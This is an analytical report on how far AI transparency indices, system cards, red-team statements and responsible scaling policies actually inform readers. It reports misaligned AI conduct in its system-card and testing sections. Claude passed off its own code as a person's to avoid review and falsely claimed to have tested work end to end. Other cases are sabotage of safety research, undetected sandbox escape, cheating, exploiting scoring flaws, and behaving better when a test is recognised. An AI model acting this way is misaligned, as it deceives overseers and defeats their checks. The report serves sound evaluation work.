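The best-known measure of coverage is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses.) A company earns one point for each of 100 items of information, called indicators, that it discloses about itself and its main model. The indicators range from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. Two researchers score every indicator independently, and the company can then respond (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). A company can earn points with any public document, including a report written for the index, so the score covers more than the model card.

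| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

A 2026 edition did not seem to be out by early December 2026.

Changes in the scoring and in which companies were included may explain some of the fall from 58 to 41. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were the same as before. The researchers had also raised the standard for some. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 edition also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which scored 22 on average. The researchers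 gathered the information for all four themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports score about twice as high, partly because they reveal information that outsiders could not have found.

The fall is much smaller among the nine companies in both editions, whose average went from about 55 to 49. Seven of these prepared their own reports both times, and their average fell only from 56 to 54. Individual scores within this group changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. Five of the seven lost points, though the tougher indicators may explain the smaller losses.

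The index therefore does not show a simple decline in transparency, but companies have clearly become less willing to take part in it. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

### Why coverage scores disagree

The AI Agent Index has 45 fields for each of its 30 agents, or 1,350 in all, which researchers filled in from public information and correspondence with developers. They found no public information for 198 fields (15%), and these gaps are concentrated in safety. For browser agents, which act on websites for their users, 64% of the safety fields were empty. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and developers of 23 disclosed none from outside testers.

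The *AI Transparency Atlas* uses software to score the documentation for each model. A program searches the web for documentation on a list of topics. Three language models then classify each topic as covered in detail, only mentioned or left out, and the majority classification is used. Safety tests and critical risks, such as help with weapons, make up 45% of the score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

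Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the documents for five leading models and in 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. This makes models harder to compare, because a reader who can't find the section on misuse doesn't know whether the developer left it out or called it something else.

xAI scored about 80% in the *Atlas* but only 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index, published in the same month. Some of the difference may be due to timing, because the index scored Grok 3, and xAI had published more by the time of Grok 4.1. The two also reward different things. The index has many indicators on training data, computing and customers, about which xAI disclosed very little. The *Atlas* gives credit for any substantive treatment of a topic, and it gives 2% of the score to token counts and only 1% to the results of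 red-teaming. A developer could score well on either measure even if its tests were poor or its results alarming, so neither can show how much a card should reassure anyone.

### A close reading of the Fable 5 card

Finding out whether a card is informative requires reading it closely. Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, did this for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card soon after its release. They didn't test the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes how the card compared with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

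CAISS found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest performance results, because the company had used its own test software, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. Other developers commonly do the same. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how rival models performed and about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data and inflate the scores. But it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

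A more serious criticism is that the card plays down bad news. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. CAISS says Anthropic reported this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The card's executive summary supports this criticism, because it omits the finding and describes Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. The section on the institute's tests starts on page 129. Anthropic's launch post similarly called misaligned behavior "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". A finding like this belongs in the summary, though readers also need the rates, because a sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%.

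CAISS also objects that the model got worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Anthropic acknowledges "some regressions" on self-harm in the executive summary. On prompt injection, it describes the model there as broadly comparable to its predecessors and highlights a record result on an outside test. The two accounts could both be accurate if they refer to different tests, but a customer who read only the summary would get a better impression than CAISS did.

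CAISS's last objection is to a hidden safeguard. In the first version of the card, Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's help with building rival advanced language models, and that this "will not be visible to the user", as a reader quoted in an online discussion titled *System Card*. Two days after the release, Anthropic revised the safeguard so that an older model handles such requests and people using its apps are notified, and it recorded the change at the front of the card. CAISS published its analysis after this revision, so its objection applied to a safeguard that Anthropic had already replaced.

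### Does the card disclose anything that hurts the developer?

Few readers can spend weeks comparing cards, but anyone can look for an admission the developer would rather have left out, like the failed test in the earlier example. Such an admission can be good evidence of care even when the card as a whole is not, because a careless developer often hasn't run the test, and one that has run it has good reason to omit a bad result.

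An informative disclosure should be specific enough to be proved wrong, and it should lose the developer customers, damage its reputation or increase its legal risk. It is less informative if someone else would have revealed the same information anyway. The table applies this test to six disclosures from 2026.

| Disclosure | Would the developer rather have left it out? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 respond worse in some ways to users who discuss suicide or self-harm | Yes. It invites criticism and possibly lawsuits, and Anthropic put it in the summary |
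| Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to compromise safety research | Yes, but a government body already knew, and the summary leaves it out |
| Anthropic would limit help to rival developers without telling users | Yes. Anthropic changed the safeguard two days later |
| Claude tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review | Partly. It is embarrassing, but it supports Anthropic's claim that the model can't replace its engineers |
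| Without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons | Partly. It is alarming, but it also advertises how capable the model is |
| An open model "may generate harmful content" | No. This is true of nearly every model |

The Fable 5 card passes the test, although some of its frankest passages also serve Anthropic's interests. The card gives five examples of Claude's shortcomings, including the attempt to avoid a second review and a false claim to have tested some work from end to end. They appear where Anthropic argues that the model can't yet do its researchers' jobs, an ability that would be a warning sign under its own safety policy. A developer that wanted to look safe would therefore have a reason to list a few such mistakes.

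Other cards from Anthropic also contain admissions, though a long card can give a frank account of a model's behavior and still omit how the developer made it. The day after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out in April, the company corrected its account of an outside evaluator's findings and removed a quote that came from a different model. In the later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had become less certain about risk after incidents in cybersecurity tests. But *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Anthropic did not disclose Mythos 5's size, architecture, training data or training methods.

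Some other developers also publish bad news. CAISS found setbacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation comparable to those in the Fable 5 card. Mamirov and colleagues credit OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation with the most extensive safety tests of the five they compared, including tests of deception and attacks by several outside organizations. But many developers don't report the results of risk tests at all. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 companies disclosed tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out.

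The table shows six developers' scores on the index. The last two columns give the share of indicators each company satisfied on risks and on the measures it trained into the model to reduce those risks.

| Developer and model | Total score | Risks | Risk-reducing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 60% | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 60% | 80% |
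| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 20% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0% | 0% |

Google's total score is higher than OpenAI's, but Google satisfied only a third as many indicators on risks. The total would badly mislead someone choosing a model on safety grounds. The scores are for the companies' main models in May 2025, so they don't reflect the fuller documents that Google and xAI published later.

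The test could also become less reliable over time. If readers come to trust developers that admit faults, other developers will learn to admit faults that do them no harm. Readers may also hold admissions against the developers that make them. Anyone who reads that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to compromise safety research may conclude that it is more dangerous than Grok 3 or Qwen 3, when all they know is that Anthropic reported the result of such a test. If customers reason this way, developers have an incentive to withhold such results.

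### Software that writes model cards

Writing a decent model card used to take a developer hours of tedious work, which is one reason so many are thin. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) showed in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* that language models can do most of this work. Their tool MCTidy rearranges an existing card under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, with a few additions. A second tool, MCGenie, writes a new card from the files that developers publish with a model, such as research papers and settings.

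Toma and colleagues had MCGenie write cards for 48 popular models and used other language models to check every statement against the files. This check found no errors in 26 of the cards (54%). The other 22 each had one to three faulty subsections, which together made up about 2% of all subsections. Most errors were mismatches with the source, such as the wrong dataset size. About a quarter were inventions, such as a model's specialty in a particular language, which MCGenie inferred from the model's name alone.

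MCGenie also filled in sections that human authors had left blank. Of the 48 original cards, 20 omitted how the developers had prepared the training data, compared with only seven of the generated cards. Much of this is a gain for readers, because the information was already somewhere in the files but nobody had copied it into the card. The tool did no better than people on ethical considerations, which it left blank in 15 cards, compared with 13 of the originals.

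A larger benchmark, *MetaGAI*, suggests that completing a card and writing a good one are separate skills. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write cards from research papers. Two filled in similar shares of the expected fields (73% and 79%), but other language models rated the quality of their cards at 3.9 and 4.6 out of 5. The models had the most trouble with abstract topics such as ethics, which the papers barely covered. Zhang and colleagues warn that errors and omissions in automatic cards could lead to misplaced trust, and they recommend treating the cards as drafts for a person to check.

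Such software weakens a well-formed model card as a signal, just as it weakens a completed reporting checklist. Clear headings and complete sections used to suggest that someone had taken care over the documentation, and perhaps over the model too, but now they may show only that someone ran a program. The *Atlas* gives developers a dashboard that shows which topics they lost points on, and a language model could write a paragraph on each missing topic in seconds.

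However, the software has made it much less plausible for developers of small models to say they had no time to write a card, so a missing card is a worse sign than it used to be.

Automatic writing should matter less for the long system cards of the largest developers. Most of the work behind a 319-page card presumably goes into the tests it describes, and a writing tool can't produce genuine results from a test that nobody ran. Automatic writing does make a card's length less informative, because software can easily turn 30 pages of findings into 300.

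### Withholding or gaming?

Developers can make a card less informative by withholding information, which often leaves a gap that readers can see. They can also game the document by filling that gap with polished but empty text, which readers may not notice. The evidence for withholding is stronger than the evidence for gaming, at least among the largest companies.

Companies admit to much of this withholding. In the reports for the 2025 Transparency Index, Amazon acknowledged not publishing the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. Anthropic's entry describes the information as proprietary for 27. Google said that figures on computing could help competitors work out its methods, and that details of its training data could help attackers tamper with it. Wan and colleagues suggest other motives, such as concern about copyright lawsuits over training data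 and lawsuits from customers harmed by a reported risk.

Companies also stopped publishing some information they had disclosed before. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the company detected people misusing its models and what it did about them, but its card for o3 contained much less on this. The companies already knew how to report this information but chose to disclose less, probably because it had become more valuable to competitors or more useful to people suing them.

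Gaming is more plausible for the cards on Hugging Face, where one sentence about possible harm is enough to make a safety section look filled in. It is also more plausible for developers that rely on a language model's card as assurance about an agent. The executive summary of the Fable 5 card is a milder case, because it directs attention away from bad news that the card does disclose.

Skill at filling in forms can also improve disclosure. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies a sample answer for each indicator. Almost every answer from IBM copied the sample's format, and IBM got the highest score in the index's history. Its answers also included facts that most other companies did not disclose, which suggests that IBM was not just gaming the index. For example, it estimated that its model had cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing.

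The five largest American developers in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, neither better writing skills nor a better template will make them disclose more.

No one knows yet whether system cards have become less informative over time. The Transparency Index counts what companies disclose, and CAISS compared only a few cards. To find a trend, someone would have to count the specific, damaging disclosures in each developer's successive cards and compare them with the problems that later came to light.

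## What does a statement that a model was red-teamed establish?

A statement that a model was red-teamed establishes very little by itself, because red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has no fixed method or length. System cards often include a claim that external experts tested the model before release. That claim would be true whether specialists attacked the finished model for a month or contractors tried an early version for an afternoon.

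### Six questions about a red-team statement

To interpret such a statement, a reader needs to know at least:

- who tested the model
- how much time and effort they spent
- which version they tested
- what access they had, and whether the safeguards were on
- what result would have counted as a failure
- who could edit the findings

Most of these appear in a longer list of questions for red teams that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*.

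The table compares three statements that Anthropic published in September 2026. The first, from the summary of the card for Claude Opus 5.5, is "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." The determination was that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. The other two statements come from the body of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. One is by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and the other describes work by Trajectory Labs, a contractor that attacked the model's safeguards against hacking.

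| | Opus 5.5 summary | METR on Mythos 5.1 | Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Not stated | Access for 10 business days | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests |
| Access | Not stated | Model with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and a staff interview | Model with safeguards on |
| What would count as failure | Not stated | No pass mark | A working attack on a publicly documented software flaw |
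| Who could edit | Not stated | Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text | Anthropic wrote the published account |

A model card's summary can make a test seem more conclusive than it was. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says the model's effect on the pace of AI research is in line with current trends and calls METR's findings "consistent with this assessment". METR did conclude that the model probably can't automate research projects lasting several weeks. But it also said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. On one task, METR saw signs of an above-trend gain in skills relevant to AI research, although it suspected that Anthropic had trained the model on similar tasks.

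Trajectory Labs' testers never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by combining its output with that of a weaker model. Anthropic reasons that the weaker model supplied the critical steps and that Fable 5.1 gave only help that its policy allows, which may well be right. Still, a one-line summary could truthfully have reported either "no working attacks" or "four working attacks", depending on whether attacks that needed a second model counted.

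A statement that a model was red-teamed can also refer to a different version from the one people use. The card for Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, includes observations that METR made by September 23 on an early snapshot. The statement can also be true while leaving out who didn't test the model, which readers may want to know. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, though other external experts did test the model.

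Anthropic's card presents METR's text as findings that METR shared. In its own copy, METR adds that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the draft. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's later review of its risk report, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing. Readers of the final text can't rule out that someone softened the findings, though a right to edit doesn't show that anyone did.

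Developers seldom state in advance what result would worry them. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams use the model to work on difficult biology problems, and graders scored none of their reports above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. Anthropic was clearer about CoBench, its internal test of whether a model can diagnose engineering problems that its staff had solved. It wrote that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%, so readers can hold the company to that number when the next model comes out.

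### Is red-teaming security theater?

Feffer and colleagues examined six early red-teaming exercises, on models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The exercises differed in purpose, method and staffing, and no standard governed what the organizers disclosed. The organizers of only half the exercises published examples of the harmful behavior they found. One team released all 38,961 of its attacks. Crowd workers with little time tended to stick to easy attacks, so risks that took more skill to probe may have gone untested.

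Meanwhile, policymakers relied heavily on the term. A US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times without specifying which flaws testers should look for or what should happen when they found them. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers still concentrate on technical flaws in models and neglect the larger systems around them.

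Red-teamers reply that their work finds real problems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by a team at Microsoft, calls skepticism healthy and describes attacks on whole products as well as on models. Test results have also changed how models are released. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. In September, after Fable 5.1 did well on hacking tests, the company put extra restrictions on it and accepted that they would block some legitimate work. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

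These examples show that testing can be useful, which Feffer and colleagues did not deny. They allowed that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. A test can guide a developer's decisions even if outsiders learn almost nothing from the published sentence about it. The two release decisions also followed from evidence about what the models could do, and Anthropic ran most of the September model's evaluations itself, so the decisions are better evidence for the value of testing than for the value of outside attackers.

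Changing or withholding a release after red-teaming is a much better signal of a developer's care than a statement that testing took place. Withholding a model costs the developer sales, which a careless developer would be less willing to give up.

### What "no serious problem found" is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how likely the testers were to find a flaw if there was one. Call this chance d, and let p be the reader's estimate, before the test, that the model has a serious flaw. If testers never report a flaw that isn't there, then after a clean result

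chance of a flaw = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

For a reader who starts at 50%, this gives:

| Chance of finding an existing flaw (d) | 0% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw after a clean result | 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

How much a reader can learn from a clean red-teaming result depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often sound models get a clean result than flawed ones. If red-teaming catches only 20% of flawed models, the reader learns hardly anything from a clean result, but if it catches 90%, the reader can be fairly confident that the model is sound. The developer could publish the same sentence in both cases.

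If the developer doesn't report the effort, a reader might think that a test with a 20% chance of finding the flaw is as likely as one with a 90% chance. The average is 55%, so a clean result should lower the estimated chance of a flaw to 31%. That may be too low, because a developer that fears bad news has a reason to commission the weaker test. It could also hire several testers and mention only those who found nothing. Suppose a flawed model goes to five independent testers, each with a 50% chance of finding the flaw. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them misses it, so a reader who hears only about a tester who found nothing should still put the chance of a flaw at about 49%.

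Effort matters most when the bad behavior is rare. In July 2026, AISI ran cybersecurity tests with internet access on and the developers' hacking safeguards off. According to eWeek, the models took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a tester would have a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 10 runs and an 8% chance in 30. Effort also matters when testers attack safeguards. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A tester who stopped after an hour on the later model would have reported a clean result, so the time to the first success is more informative than a bare pass.

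Good testers sometimes acknowledge the limits of their own tests. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Readers also need to know how often the model refused to take part. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models and reported their refusals, which matter because a model that declines a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. Leaving refusals out can also make a result look worse. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on later AISI research, Mythos 5.2 escaped a simulated isolated environment undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried. But it refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs overall. The 45% is the better measure of the model's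 ability to escape undetected.

### When the model recognizes the test

A test result can also become less informative because the model adapts, even if the developer is honest. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even an accurate report of a careful test will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

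Published figures on evaluation awareness measure different things. The highest comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't show that the model was sure, or that it acted differently as a result.

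Anthropic has repeatedly acknowledged the problem. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, it called rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the awareness may be more common than the company believes. In the November card for Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts from an automated audit were judged to show that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator examined the transcripts with tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share that scored 6 or more.

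The 43% is closer to what readers need than the 96%. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behavior. A model that double-checked its arithmetic because it suspected a test could count the same as one that hid dangerous behavior.

Models can recognize a test without disclosing it, so counting only disclosures can be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The disclosures alone would have suggested that awareness was falling. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to get better at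 concealing their awareness. Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only 6-minute problems.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a test of their behavior. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it shows why a low cheating rate in a test that the model recognizes could be badly misleading for one model and roughly right for another.

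Suppose a test would catch a flawed model 90% of the time if the model didn't recognize it as a test. If the model recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does, the chance of catching it drops to 18%. A clean result then lowers a 50% estimate that the model is flawed only to 45%, instead of 9%. Real models don't always behave well when they suspect a test, so this is close to the worst case.

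Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from bad results much less than from good ones. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo's tests of Meta's model Muse Spark, which called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and still took covert actions. In a more serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during AISI's July tests. When AISI replicated the behavior, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

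### Tests that hold up better

A result is harder to dispute if anyone could check it. In one test of Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic had another model play the attacker, with at most 400 calls per attempt. Each task had a concrete goal, and a program checked whether the attacker had reached it. Anthropic used eight runs for each model it compared. The contractor 10a Labs reported that the model's refusals were "consistently restrictive" after more than 6,700 prompts. That is reassuring, but two testers could disagree much more easily about what "restrictive" means than about whether an attacker had reached a concrete goal.

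Checkable results also help with evaluation awareness, though mainly when the model succeeds. If the check is sound, a model can't solve a hard task by pretending, so a success shows that it has the ability. A failure may not show that it lacks the ability, because a model that suspects it is being tested can fail on purpose. But checks are not always sound. For example, peralice found that Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

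A clean result is easiest to interpret when the testers have measured how often their method misses flaws they already know about. In July 2026, AISI described doing this with a monitor designed to detect cheating by models. The researchers ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, estimated the share it missed, and presented their later counts as lower bounds. If such a monitor catches 75% of known cases and flags cheating in 6% of runs, with no false alarms, readers need both figures to estimate that the true rate is 8%.

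Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and see whether testers find it. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, gives the personal view that testers can usually find hidden goals deliberately built into a model if the model is aware of them, but warns that future cases may be harder. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, and examples that people found by hand exclude any flaws they missed. A detection rate measured on known flaws is therefore probably too high for unknown ones. It still gives readers a value for d, which a statement that experts tested the model does not.

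## Do responsible scaling policies bind developers or describe what they already do?

Frontier safety frameworks consist mostly of promises, unlike system cards and red-team statements. Readers can learn something from a promise if they would notice the developer breaking it, and if breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it. Otherwise a careless developer can easily promise as much as a careful one.

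### If a model crosses the line

In a typical framework, the developer names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and commits to certain safeguards if a model has it. For example, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) covers models that could significantly help people with only an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon. Anthropic protects such models with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These include classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and security controls that make the model harder to steal.

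The tests that scaling policies rely on are often their weak point. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its models had begun to pass most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

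Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025, and says it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with its policy. This is probably the best example of a developer adding a substantial safeguard because of its framework, although we have only the company's word that it wouldn't have built the classifiers anyway. Anthropic also called the costs reasonable, so we can't tell from this case what it would do if a safeguard threatened its business.

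In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that for biological weapons the bigger danger was many users getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but anyone relying on the earlier version would have expected protection that the company no longer promised when the standard took effect.

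Something similar had happened in 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed these lapses, which outsiders would not otherwise have learned about. The company judged that they posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Both changes moved the policy closer to what the company was already doing.

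### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

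The promise always had an exception, which at first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would have to press the US government to act.

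Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, conceded in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Commenters on the post disagreed about what supporters of such policies had promised. One quoted an earlier essay that said developers would delay "if needed" and argued that it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not delaying". Another pointed out that the essay also discussed escape clauses.

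The table summarizes the main versions.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced safety levels and an implied pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Made testing rules more flexible and broadened the exception for less careful rivals |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the pause language and added a Roadmap and Risk Reports |
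| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause anyway |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold and gave fewer employees the full Risk Reports |

### What replaced it

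In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought every leading developer should do. The next table gives three examples from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| If models can | Anthropic plans to | Every developer should argue convincingly that |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Misuse or theft of the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely |
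| Sabotage important work if they turn against their developer | Report on the models' behavior, its monitoring and the level of risk | The models won't commit sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | Do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and improve its tests | Even state-backed attackers and the company's own chief executive couldn't use the models to cause catastrophe |

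The first plan describes safeguards that already existed, and the second is mainly a plan to publish information. Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry standard in both cases but can't guarantee it.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. The first will seldom arise because, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The second arises only if every such competitor is careful. The policy therefore requires no delay in a close race against careless competitors, which is the case that worries Anthropic most.

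Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which Anthropic promises to grade itself publicly. One goal was to build an internal method that could bypass Anthropic's own classifiers at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on October 6, 2026. Because Anthropic set the date and the comparison in advance, it could have failed visibly, although it still judged the result itself.

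Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report describes the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about its models' abilities and behavior, and the safeguards in place. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are also creating risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic set out its case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims and included Claude's review of the argument.

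Anthropic must either keep following the practices it describes in a Risk Report or disclose noteworthy departures. Readers can therefore check its descriptions against later reports and any leaks or outside reviews.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic mainly argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also thought it could not build some of the safeguards it would eventually need without help. According to a RAND report it cited, nobody could yet achieve the report's highest security level,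 which would withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. When test results are ambiguous, staff can reach the convenient conclusion without lying. A harsher penalty for crossing a threshold can thus make a developer's statement about whether it has crossed one less informative.

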